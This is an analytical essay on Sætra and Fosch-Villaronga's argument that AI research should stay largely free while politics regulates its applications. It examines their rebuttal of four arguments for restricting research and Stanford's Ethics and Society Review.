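# Henrik Skaug Sætra and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga on AI research and its consequences for society

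## What do Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga say about AI research and society?

Scientists have often produced knowledge that other people used to do harm. The physics behind the atomic bomb is the classic case, and it left a lasting debate about whether to restrain research because of its possible consequences. Henrik Skaug Sætra and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga (2021) took up that debate for artificial intelligence in *Research in AI has Implications for Society*. They argue that scientists should be largely free to investigate what they choose, ethicists should evaluate the results, and governments should decide how society may use them.

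Sætra is a political scientist who writes on the ethics and social effects of technology. In 2021 he was an associate professor at Østfold University College in Norway. He now holds the same rank at the University of Oslo, where he belongs to a group on regenerative technologies, according to his staff page, *Henrik Skaug Sætra*. Fosch-Villaronga is a legal scholar who studies the regulation of robots and AI, especially in healthcare. When the article came out, he was an assistant professor at eLaw, the centre for law and digital technology at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He is now associate professor and director of research there, according to his Leiden University profile, *Eduard Fosch Villaronga*.

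Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga ask a narrower question than their title suggests. They take it as uncontroversial that scientists must follow ethical standards while they work, and ask whether society should restrict research that already meets those standards because someone might misuse the outcome. Their examples include autonomous weapons, sex robots, facial recognition and lifelike child robots for treating paedophilia. Existing policy gives little help with such cases. They think responsible research and innovation, a European framework under which researchers are meant to consider social consequences during their work, offers little guidance on how to proceed when those consequences look too harmful.

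Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga argue that society should regulate how results are applied outside research and mostly leave the research itself alone. They attach two conditions. Society must directly control some research, such as work on dangerous viruses, and experiments must take place in a controlled environment that keeps harm away from the public. The second condition is hard to meet in AI because, as they point out, large technology companies do much of the research and tend to experiment on ordinary users.

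### Encouraging development and questioning use

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga observe that people in public debate tend to encourage the development of technology and question only its use, without asking whether engineers should develop it at all. They find this tendency in a 2018 framework by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who weigh the risks of overusing and misusing AI against the lost opportunities of underusing it. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga read Floridi and colleagues as assuming that society will take up AI in any case. They see a similar outlook in the slogan of the European project INBOTS, "inclusive robotics for a better society", and in UNESCO's praise of engineering education as essential to improving societies.

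Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga question the habit of letting AI development go ahead and scrutinizing how AI is used, but they end up fairly close to it. They argue for this arrangement, whereas others assume it, and they want governments to back the scrutiny with binding rules.

Any such arrangement faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still shape a technology while it is young, but they do not yet understand what it will do, and by the time its effects are clear it has matured and become hard to control. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga add the sociologist Bruno Latour's observation that successful technical work becomes invisible, because people stop looking at how a device works once it runs well. They see these two ideas as one source of the call for tighter control over technology, and so over the science behind it.

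The Collingridge dilemma is also a problem for Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga's own position. They are wary of early rules, and they mention the European Parliament's concern that robots could dehumanise care, which might hold back robots that give people more privacy at mealtimes by helping them eat. But a government that waits until a result is applied has missed the best time to shape the technology. They reply, in effect, that regulators lack knowledge at the early stage and that stopping research would keep them from getting it. Society would also lose the benefits of the technology, and perhaps the means to prevent other harms. This answer is reasonable as long as governments act promptly when a result leaves the laboratory. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga expressly set aside the practical question of how governments can do that.

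### The three domains

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga base their answer on a division of labour between science, ethics and politics. Science produces new knowledge, ethics evaluates what that knowledge implies, and politics sets the boundaries of science and regulates how people may apply its results. For example, free scientists may make autonomous weapons possible, ethicists work out the criteria for judging whether anyone should build or use them, and politicians decide. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call it "conflation" to let one domain take over the function of another.

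Each domain therefore has limits. Scientists should not govern. Ethicists may advise and condemn whatever they like, but they cannot mandate or enforce anything. Politicians make the rules, and in a democracy they do so as the citizens' elected representatives. They should not present themselves as authorities on ethical truth, since their task is to keep order among people with many different ethical beliefs.

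Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga compare this scheme to the political division of powers because separate bodies can specialise in separate tasks and can also balance and counteract one another. The need for this balance explains why they care so much about the independence of ethics. An ethicist who depends on a laboratory or a company for a living is badly placed to act as a check on it.

In a footnote, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga relax the limit on ethicists by allowing politicians to delegate to them the authority to evaluate a project's safety. They call this "often both necessary and unproblematic", because the ethicists then act on a political mandate. A review board with the legal power to refuse an experiment would fit this description. The source of the authority therefore matters more to them than the profession of the person who exercises it.

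If politics may draw the boundaries of science, and may hand part of that work to ethicists, the division of powers determines who may restrict research but not whether they should. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call politics the final arbiter of how and when society may pursue and deploy scientific developments. A legislature that banned a line of AI research after hearing from ethicists would have respected all three functions. To show that the ban would still be a mistake, they need a separate argument for the freedom of science, which they look for in Robert Merton's sociology.

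### Merton's norms

In 1942 the American sociologist Merton described the ethos of science in four norms. Universalism means judging a claim regardless of who makes it. Communism means sharing findings. Disinterestedness means not working for private advantage, and organized skepticism means suspending judgment and exempting no belief from questioning. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga base their case on universalism and organized skepticism, which they consider the most relevant to the division of labour.

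Under universalism, a scientist's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities have no bearing on whether a finding is true. Merton remarked that a chauvinist may strike foreign scientists from the history books but will still need their formulas. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that nobody should suppress research because of who did it, and they later use this conclusion to help reject one of four arguments for restricting research. They also hold that a scientist's morals should not affect how the work is evaluated, and that people should remain willing to discuss even immoral ideas.

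Universalism also requires that science be open to everyone with the talent for it, and here Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call for more political involvement. They argue that if women, LGBT people or people with disabilities are scarce in science, the marketplace of ideas works badly because some ideas never reach it. Equal opportunity on paper is not enough, since past injustice can recreate the same barriers in practice. They want social reform to address this problem rather than leaving it to science, and they cite with approval the European Union's direct intervention on sex and gender in research. They therefore accept some political direction of research, though they oppose its suppression.

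Organized skepticism supports free inquiry more directly. In Merton's account, scientists suspend judgment, rely on empirical and logical criteria, and treat nothing as sacred. Following John Stuart Mill, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga say that a scientist who challenges an established truth will either find it unfounded or help people understand why it matters. They think the norm requires keeping the domains separate, because a scientist cannot suspend judgment while also enforcing a moral or political view.

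The norm protects scientists from being told what to conclude, but it is less clear that it protects their choice of what to study. If a parliament refused to fund research on facial recognition, scientists would still be free to doubt everything in the remaining fields. To defend the choice of subject, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga rely on the idea that progress is serendipitous and nobody can foresee which free inquiry will lead to it. This is plausible and relevant, but they assert it briefly and offer no evidence on how much progress a given restriction would prevent.

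Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga also admit that the norms have little force. Scientists disagree about what their ethos contains, and the norms are not legally binding. When Google's software labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas in 2015, the company apologised, and three years later it removed gorillas from the labels. They give this as an example of how breaches of such norms often end in an apology or a quick fix. The norms' weakness is a good reason to insist on regulation, as they do, but it also means the norms do little to guarantee that free researchers will behave well.

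### What the authors fear from conflation

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga expect that merging any two of science, ethics and politics will damage both. If ethics merges with science, ethical objections restrict research at an early stage and stifle innovation. Ethics also loses its freedom, because it is exposed to the interests of science and, in the case of AI, very often to those of business. They think this exposure leads to ethics washing, the use of ethical talk to look responsible or to ward off binding rules. If science merges with politics, scientists gain undue influence over government, which moves towards technocracy, or rule by experts, and research becomes politicized. They say least about merging ethics with politics, which they expect to moralize politics and politicize ethics.

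Their main example from AI policy comes from the European Union. In 2018 the European Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG) of 52 members to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published that December, had a chapter on fundamental rights, principles and values labelled "Ethical Purpose". According to the definition quoted in Silicon Republic's *EU expert group wants your say on draft AI ethics guidelines*, trustworthy AI had to respect fundamental rights, applicable regulation and core values to ensure an "ethical purpose". But a company has to obey regulation and can choose whether to follow an ethical principle, so if both are called ethics, a legal duty may start to look voluntary.

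Twelve researchers at Tilburg University raised this objection during the public consultation. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga quote their *Response on the draft ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI* (Noorman, Keymolen and colleagues, 2019), in which they insisted that law and ethics differ in rationale and function. They warned that blurring the two could play down the central role of law and make ethics another name for industry self-regulation.

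The expert group had already changed the text by the time Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga repeated the criticism. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reports that more than 500 people commented on the draft and that many complained it conflated ethics and law. The group appointed a small legal task force to fix this. Under the final guidelines of April 2019, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, with law and ethics as separate components, and the group says it does not mean to replace regulation. In June 2019 the same experts advised the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect human lives.

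Smuha coordinated the group and has an interest in defending it, but the change in wording is documented, and the 2021 article does not mention it. The episode shows that the confusion Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga fear can occur in an official document, and that the experts corrected it within four months, after outsiders objected. The confusion was supposed to lead to voluntary ethics crowding out law, but the experts' later advice suggests the opposite. Smuha's view is close to that of Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga, in that she thinks society needs both law and ethics and neither can substitute for the other.

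### Value judgments inside science

The whole scheme depends on scientists being able to produce knowledge and leave its moral evaluation to others. Many philosophers of science doubt that they can. In *Values in Science*, Heather Douglas describes three challenges to the ideal of value-free science. The first is descriptive and grew out of feminist critiques of how scientists work in practice. The second is that it may be impossible to separate epistemic values, which serve knowledge, from moral or political ones. The third, normative challenge is that value-free science would be a bad ideal even if scientists could attain it, because scientists can be wrong and other people suffer the consequences.

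According to the argument from error, scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A sensible decision depends on what would happen if the hypothesis turned out to be false. Suppose a toxicologist examines tissue from animals exposed to a chemical, and it is unclear whether some samples show a tumour. Counting the doubtful samples as tumours makes it more likely that regulators will ban a harmless product, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely that people will fall ill. The toxicologist cannot learn from the samples which mistake is worse. An AI researcher is in the same position when deciding how many errors a facial recognition system can make, and on whose faces, and still be called accurate.

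In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner drew the general conclusion that "the scientist qua scientist makes value judgements" (quoted in Politi, 2024, *Who ought to look towards the horizon?*). Douglas extends this argument, using studies of the pollutant dioxin as her example. She holds that the consequences of error matter when scientists choose a method, characterise their data and interpret the results.

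Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga grant that science always involves values, and they cite the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Janet Kourany on the debates about how far society should control science. They reply that the three domains can never be fully separated, but that their functions must remain intact. They encourage collaboration and want work in each domain to draw on the others.

This reply meets part of the objection. A regulator can still decide whether a chemical may go on sale after a toxicologist has weighed the harm of missing a tumour. Politicians or ethicists could also set some of the standards of evidence in advance, which would suit Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga's scheme well. But many of the choices Douglas has in mind arise sample by sample during the work, and nobody can refer each of them to a committee. When scientists make these choices, they perform a little of the function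 that Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga assign to ethics. The separation is therefore easier to defend for decisions about what society does with a finding than for the making of the finding itself. Organized skepticism, which calls on scientists to suspend judgment, does not remove this difficulty.

Kitcher and Kourany also consider the choice of research topics. Politi places them and Douglas in a wider debate on the social responsibility of science, in which scientists are expected to produce reliable results, avoid harm, and also align their research with society's needs and democratically held values. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga leave some room for this, since they allow politicians to encourage work in particular fields as long as they do not suppress work in others. Yet they also accept that scientific activity is scarce. When a government moves money and researchers into one field, it takes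 them from another, and a scientist who loses funding as a result may see little difference between encouragement and restriction.

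## Why do they reject four arguments for restricting research?

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga test their division of labour on four arguments that society should suppress a line of research: because it is certainly unethical, because someone could use it unethically, because it distracts from something more important, or because of who is doing it. They write out the premises of each argument, then remove or replace the premise that lets one domain take over the function of another.

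### Research that is certainly unethical

Argument A starts from a moral judgment that some approach has problematic implications. The other premises are that nobody should conduct morally problematic science and that a particular project relies on the approach. The conclusion is that society should suppress the project.

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga leave the moral judgment to ethicists and reject the premise that nobody should conduct morally problematic science. They replace it with the premise that a community should regulate how the work is applied, according to its political will and the context. For example, a sex robot may be acceptable if it helps a person with a disability but not if it reinforces misogyny.

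Their main example is a paper from Harrisburg University in the United States, *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*. In 2020 the university announced that the software could tell from a picture of a face whether someone was a criminal, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and that Springer would publish the work. The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter asking Springer to withdraw its offer, speak out against predicting criminality from criminal justice data, and turn down similar studies in future. Springer did not publish the paper. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga say opponents suppressed it "before its scientific credentials could be properly evaluated".

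Springer gave a different account in VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. The publisher said that it had never accepted the paper, that the paper had gone through "a thorough peer review process", and that the series editor decided to reject it on 16 June and told the authors on 22 June. The news report *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality is inherently discriminatory* dates the open letter 22 June, which by Springer's account was six days after the editor's decision. MIT Technology Review, whose coverage Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga cite, also reported that the rejection came during peer review, as MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias* noted at the time.

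The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the paper failed an ordinary scientific review. Springer kept the reviewers' reasons confidential and had an interest in showing that it had not given in to a campaign. The reviewers may also have known of the controversy, since the university had first announced the paper in early May and taken the announcement down after harsh criticism.

The signatories also called the premises and methods of such research scientifically unsound. VentureBeat quotes their argument that the American legal system treats people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, which distorts the data. Software trained on such data may learn whom the system punishes rather than who commits crimes. Its accuracy score would not reveal the mistake if the answers used to check it came from the same data. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga mention the charge of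 unsound science but build argument A from the moral charge alone, so they do not address the part of the letter that their own norm of organized skepticism would support.

The request that Springer refrain from publishing similar studies fits argument A better, because it would exclude papers that nobody had yet reviewed. The *Journal of Big Data* did publish one such paper, *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, in which Hashemi and Hall used deep learning to look for criminality in faces. Other scientists criticised the methods, and the article now carries a retraction label. Publication exposed the work to open criticism, as Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga would wish, but it also gave it the standing of a journal article before the retraction.

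Their refutation of A also has a logical problem. They say that the premise "morally problematic science should not be conducted" assumes that ethicists should determine what science goes ahead, but the premise does not specify who should decide. A parliament could adopt it and pass a law, or a researcher could apply it to her own plans, and neither would mean that ethics had taken over the function of politics.

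They could have made a better objection to the step from "nobody should do this" to "society should suppress it". Most people think it wrong to lie to a friend, but few want a law against it. Similarly, someone could believe that the Harrisburg researchers should never have started their project and still oppose giving anyone the power to stop them.

The replacement premise does not settle whether to restrict research either. Someone can agree that communities should regulate applications and still think research needs limits too. To answer this objection, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga have to assume that society can let research proceed and still control what others do with it. The Harrisburg case casts some doubt on this assumption, because the university presented the software as a tool for law enforcement from the start.

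### Research that someone could use unethically

Argument B requires only that harm be possible. Its premises are that nobody knows all the consequences of a line of research, that some of the possible ones are morally problematic, and that nobody should pursue science that may lead to morally problematic applications. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga compare this to the precautionary principle, under which the possibility of serious harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the danger. They again reject the premise that would stop the research. They would instead have a community regulate the application after considering the possible good and bad consequences.

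They illustrate B with facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM and Amazon responded to criticism of police use of the technology. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga write that both stopped developing it for the police, but according to Vice's *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime*, IBM said it would no longer develop or sell facial recognition for law enforcement, while Amazon only suspended police use of its Rekognition system for one year. Vice's reporters asked 45 other companies whether they would stop selling the technology to the police, and most did not reply. The facial recognition company Clearview instead cancelled its contracts with everyone except law enforcement.

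Clearview helps explain why some critics think nobody should have developed facial recognition. They expect some company to offer any use that is legal and profitable. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga reply that facial recognition could also help blind people communicate, and that a ban on research would lose this benefit. They also cite leg exoskeletons, which engineers first developed for warfare and which later proved useful in rehabilitation. They give no evidence of how much blind people would gain, but their argument requires only that one technique can have both good and bad uses. A law that permitted only the good uses would keep the benefit. Clearview's conduct is also a reason to prefer such a law to voluntary promises, because IBM's withdrawal did not stop other companies from supplying the police.

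As they state it, though, B is too easy to refute. Almost any research may lead to some bad application, so the argument would forbid nearly all science. They mention a more moderate version, which balances the probability of harm against the expected benefits, and say that it leaves the core of the argument unchanged. But this version is much harder to reject, because it requires the same weighing of consequences as their own replacement premise, just earlier, before the research takes place. To defeat it, they would have to show that the earlier weighing is too unreliable or too burdensome to be worth doing, even when the possible harm is very great.

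They also "trust" ethics and politics to be effective enough to prevent undesirable uses. Later they say that society has already partly lost control over how people apply science, because regulators let AI research grow in private companies with little regulation. If regulators cannot control a particular use, the case for stopping the research behind it is stronger.

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga accept a form of B themselves when they make an exception for research on dangerous viruses, which they say "must clearly be regulated and under societal control". A government controls a virus laboratory because the virus might escape or someone might misuse the results, without waiting for proof that an experiment will hurt someone. It can regulate the research without suppressing it, by licensing the laboratory and letting the work go on. But regulation still restricts the research as well as its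 application, which their replacement premise does not provide for.

They do not explain why viruses are different. One plausible reason is that a laboratory accident can harm the public before anyone applies the research, so regulating applications would come too late. On that reasoning, a study of facial recognition on stored photographs would remain unrestricted, but a government could control an experiment with an AI system that might cause damage outside the laboratory. Another possible reason is the scale of the harm, since even a small chance of a pandemic may justify control. This reason could also cover AI research that is safe to carry out but whose published results would let many people do great damage. How much AI research falls under the exception depends on which reason they have in mind.

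### Research that distracts from something more important

Argument C relies on what Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call the "great chain of ethics", a ranking of moral problems by importance. In the version they imagine, structural racism ranks above animal rights, which rank above climate change. Scientific work and public attention are scarce, so if nobody should do research that draws effort away from the worst problem, society should suppress research on the lesser ones.

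The first premise of argument C, as printed, is that it is "impossible" to rank ethical wrongs. This must be a misprint for "possible", because the next premise ranks one issue above another, and Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call the first premise false on the grounds that people in a pluralistic world disagree about such rankings. The same sentence opens their replacement argument, where it makes sense, so it may have been copied into the wrong list. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, confirms the intended meaning by calling the "hierarchy of ethics" an erroneous notion.

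Once the premise is corrected, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga object that science policy cannot be based on a moral ranking. When people disagree about which problem is worst, the only way to impose a ranking is to use political power to enforce one ethical view. They consider this flaw so serious that they replace the whole argument. The new argument has three premises: nobody can rank ethical wrongs, various problems threaten society or its citizens in different ways, and politics exists to preserve both society and its citizens. The conclusion is that politics should encourage a better understanding of all these problems.

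Disagreement does not show that ranking is impossible, however, and a government with a limited research budget has to rank. Even if it encourages work on every threat, as Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga recommend, it must decide how much funding each should get. *The flawed case against more-than-human rights*, an OpenGlobalRights defence of rights for nature, animals and robots, cites them for a more defensible version of their view, that society should set its priorities through politics, preferably by democratic deliberation. Under this version, priorities can be ranked, but a critic's own ranking does not settle what others may study.

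Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga illustrate C with work on robot rights by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk, quoting the complaint that the debate diverts moral philosophy from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable groups. The complaint is older than this dispute. The literature review *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) reports that Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote an essay on robot rights in 1988, recalled Pakistani colleagues mocking him for worrying about robots when the colleagues themselves lacked human rights.

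Birhane and van Dijk (2020) do make the complaint in *Robot Rights?*, calling the entire discussion "completely misguided". Their main reason is that being human means living in a body and taking part in social practices, whereas robots are artifacts people use within those practices, so a robot is not the kind of thing that anyone could grant or deny rights. This reasoning does not depend on a ranking of moral problems.

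Birhane and van Dijk then turn to what they regard as the real issue, citing a 2019 case in which a delivery robot blocked a kerb ramp and trapped Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, in the road. They compare asking whether a ban on such robots would infringe the robots' rights to protecting the gun instead of the victim.

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga take most of their quotations from Birhane and van Dijk's essay *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, published in the magazine *Noema*, and one quotation reverses the original meaning. They quote a concern with the "democratic distribution of power" in AI, but Birhane and van Dijk wrote "undemocratic". They also report that Birhane and van Dijk call robot rights "perverse". In the essay, the word applies to a call for robot rights in the current reality of AI. Birhane and van Dijk think such rights would mean more rights and less accountability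 for technology companies.

Neither the essay nor the conference paper calls for suppressing research. Birhane and van Dijk write that theorising about consciousness and agency is "not a bad endeavor in and of itself". They find it detestable to treat it as a pressing ethical issue while AI harms vulnerable people, and they want those who claim to care about AI ethics to spend their time and energy on the people being harmed. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga's own scheme allows ethicists to give this kind of advice about priorities. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga added the premise that nobody should conduct science that distracts from the worst problem, and the conclusion that society should suppress such science.

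Birhane and van Dijk could still be wrong that work on robot rights is a distraction. They offer no evidence that it reduces work on biased algorithms, and a philosopher who gave up robot rights might not turn to biased algorithms instead. It is also hard to know in advance which questions will matter. In 2024 Robert Long, Patrick Butlin and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should begin to prepare. This gives some support to Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga's defence of unfashionable research, though Birhane and van Dijk would dispute that such systems are possible.

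Birhane and van Dijk have since developed their case against defenders of robot rights. The philosopher David Gunkel, one of their main opponents, argues that people have often denied rights to other humans by defining them as less than human, and that the exclusion of machines deserves the same scrutiny. Birhane and van Dijk answered in their 2020 paper that listing slaves and women alongside robots dehumanises those people.

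Birhane and van Dijk returned to the subject four years later with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), they argue that robot rights would resemble the rights of corporations, which have weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. They call the idea a "smoke screen" that could protect companies from legal accountability. They also compare robot rights to gun owners' rights in the United States, which they think the Supreme Court has put above public safety.

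This later case is closer to argument B than to argument C, because it concerns what companies might do with the idea of robot rights. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga's objection to moral rankings therefore does not answer it, but their reply to B might, since a legislature can let philosophers discuss robot rights and refuse to enact them. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) repeats the distraction complaint in a milder form. It claims that robot-rights scholarship "can divert attention" from the immediate risks of AI, but also that the debate contains ideas that could help refocus it on human vulnerability.

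Sætra's reason for defending the debate is not that he favours robot rights. In his own 2021 article, he criticises the relational approach, on which a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. Supporters say the approach moves ethics beyond its focus on human beings, but Sætra argues that it puts human values back at the centre.

### Research by the wrong person

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga divide the last argument, D, into two versions. D1 is the argument that scientists should leave a subject to members of another group if those members are better placed to understand it. Their example is a light-skinned researcher who studies structural racism in algorithms. The idea comes from standpoint theory, the view that people's social position affects what they can know and that marginalised people may see things others miss.

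They accept that such advantages are everywhere. They remove, without replacing it, the premise that only people with the advantage should do the research. Nobody can tell from a person's group how much that person will understand, and an outsider may notice something that insiders have overlooked. Ranking all the different advantages also seems nearly impossible to them. They would encourage people with relevant experience to study the subject but keep it open to everyone else, as universalism requires.

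This refutation is sound, but few people may hold the view it refutes. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga quote Jennifer Nash on epistemic advantage, but they acknowledge that she does not say only marginalised people should speak on a subject, just that her idea "could suggest" dismissing others. They also trace all four arguments to a conflation of science, ethics and politics. This diagnosis fits D1 poorly, because a claim about who is competent to study racism is largely a claim about how to do good science. Their refutation of D1 relies on universalism, and the division between the domains adds little to it.

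D2 is the argument that research should be restricted when the scientist has behaved unethically in an unrelated matter, because only people with good ethics should do science. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga imagine someone who invents glasses that let people with face blindness recognise faces, then makes an offensive public statement about women and dark-skinned people. They reject the premise about good ethics, again on grounds of universalism. They add that science would become impossible if the worth of a finding depended on its author's character, because so much past science came from people who acted badly or from institutions that excluded others.

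Their example is less clear-cut than they intend, because the scientist's views may affect the work. Someone who holds dark-skinned people in contempt might not check whether the glasses recognise their faces. Universalism still gives the right answer, which is to test the glasses on many kinds of faces and judge them by the results. The offensive statement is a reason to test the glasses carefully, but not to withhold them if they pass.

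The protection covers the findings more than the scientist's career. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga say that scientists have no right to commit crimes or break an employer's ethical guidelines, and no claim to public admiration. A university could therefore dismiss the inventor for breaking its rules, even if this ended the research, as long as other scientists remained free to use and build on the invention.

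## Who should answer for the consequences of research?

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga argue that if scientists may study what they like, governments should do most of the work of dealing with the consequences. They reason that if nobody demands that scientists and technology companies themselves be ethical, society needs "a robust and more active government" that makes policy with the help of ethicists. Scientists would keep some duties, but fewer than European research policy would give them.

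### What remains for scientists

Responsible research and innovation (RRI), the European framework on the social consequences of research, asks five things of researchers, as Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga summarise it:

- anticipate the harm their work could do
- reflect on how they frame problems and solutions
- include the people their work concerns, from an early stage
- respond when the work no longer fits society's changing needs and values
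- be transparent, so that the public can examine and discuss the research

They accept that these exercises may help developers see which public values are at stake, but they object to leaving scientists to do it all alone. Scientists are experts in their own disciplines, not in ethics, so they are often badly placed to judge the ethical consequences of their work. A scientist who took on every role would be a jack of all trades, and would also hold power that ought to be divided. They contrast their view with Sattarov's (2019) argument that power is so bound up with science that scientists should become ethicists too. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga would rather have politicians regulate science and business properly.

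In one sentence of this discussion, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga recommend collaboration that will "allow for a conflation of disciplines", which seems to contradict their thesis that science, ethics and politics should not be conflated. They probably meant collaboration that avoids conflation, because they go on to describe a harm in the same sentence, a blurred capacity to assess the limits of new technology. Quoting the sentence as evidence that they want scientists to become ethicists would be a mistake.

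Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga do require scientists to follow strict research ethics, to be open enough for others to monitor their work, and to take "a precautionary approach that respects fundamental rights". The call for precaution is surprising because they reject the argument that society should suppress research that someone could use unethically. The two positions are compatible if precaution concerns how scientists work rather than what they study. For example, a team that studies how software reads emotions could collect less data and test it on fewer people. But the team would have to foresee the harm before it could take such precautions, and foreseeing harm is also the first item on RRI's list. So in practice, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga disagree with RRI less about what scientists should think about than about who should help them and who has the final say.

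Some writers doubt that developers can answer for AI, because a system that learns by trial and error may do things they could not predict, and it seems unfair to blame them for that. These writers call this a "responsibility gap". Sætra has argued elsewhere that the gap is illusory. If people could escape responsibility this way, they could take risks and leave everyone else to bear the consequences. He concludes that new developments in AI make active regulation more necessary.

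Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga want research ethics to apply in companies as well as universities. They argue that companies should not be free to experiment on the public with personality profiles, facial recognition and nudging (using subtle prompts to steer behaviour). They acknowledge the legal scholar Julie Cohen's objection that the technology industry is not unregulated, but reply that stricter and more proactive rules are possible. They don't say who would enforce research ethics inside a company.

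### Ethical review as a condition of funding

Even in a university, the usual ethics committee would not examine the consequences that concern Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga. American institutional review boards protect the people who take part in a study, so an AI project without human subjects may receive no ethical review. Under federal rules quoted on Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, the boards must also not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

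Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, applicants for certain AI grants add a statement to their proposal about the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own design applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

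The funder first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. One comes from the proposal's broad field and the other brings a different perspective. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases, clears some proposals at once and asks other applicants to respond. As a last resort, it can advise against funding, but the funder decides. The funder releases no money until the process is complete.

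In one case, researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. They recognised that oppressive employers or governments might use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific measures, they described how they would protect their data, which didn't address misuse of the sensor outside the laboratory. They then agreed to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although a company could still copy the sensor and leave the privacy features out.

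The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, heard from 23 of the 35 projects, and interviewed 16 researchers from 15 projects. They report that 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and that all were willing to use it again.

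These results are encouraging but weak. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied for the grants because of the review. Those who disliked the process may also have been less likely to answer. A researcher's report that a design changed does not show that the change prevented harm.

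The review has continued and grown. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that, by November 2024, its reviewers had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of inequality in 60%. The institute urged the foundation to ask its own applicants about possible harm to society, since they already have to describe the benefits. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call still requires the ethics statement and lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria.

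The ESR avoids the objection to leaving scientists to handle ethics alone, because people from philosophy, history, medicine and other fields advise them. It fits the rest of the 2021 scheme less well. Its authority comes from a university funder, not politicians, so the footnote that lets politicians delegate safety evaluations to ethicists does not cover it. The panel members are also the applicants' colleagues, and the ESR keeps their first comments anonymous to protect those relationships. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga would have reason to doubt the panel's independence.

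They also fear that early ethical objections will stifle innovation. In its first year, the panel changed some projects and stopped none, which gives little support to this fear. They could still be right, because nobody knows which projects researchers decided not to propose.

Another Stanford team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. After the panel asked for stronger safeguards, the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. According to Stanford HAI, they then went back voluntarily to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. According to the 2021 scheme, politicians should have supplied the rules, but they had not, so scientists and ethicists had to work out what to do themselves.

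Scientific conferences could also review ethics before the work is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recommends that conferences require a preliminary ethics submission, because data collection and experiments may be complete by the time reviewers see a full paper. It also recommends that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics concerns when they resubmit a rejected paper. Often only one reviewer raises such a concern, and the next conference's reviewers may never hear of it.

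### Whether other disciplines take part

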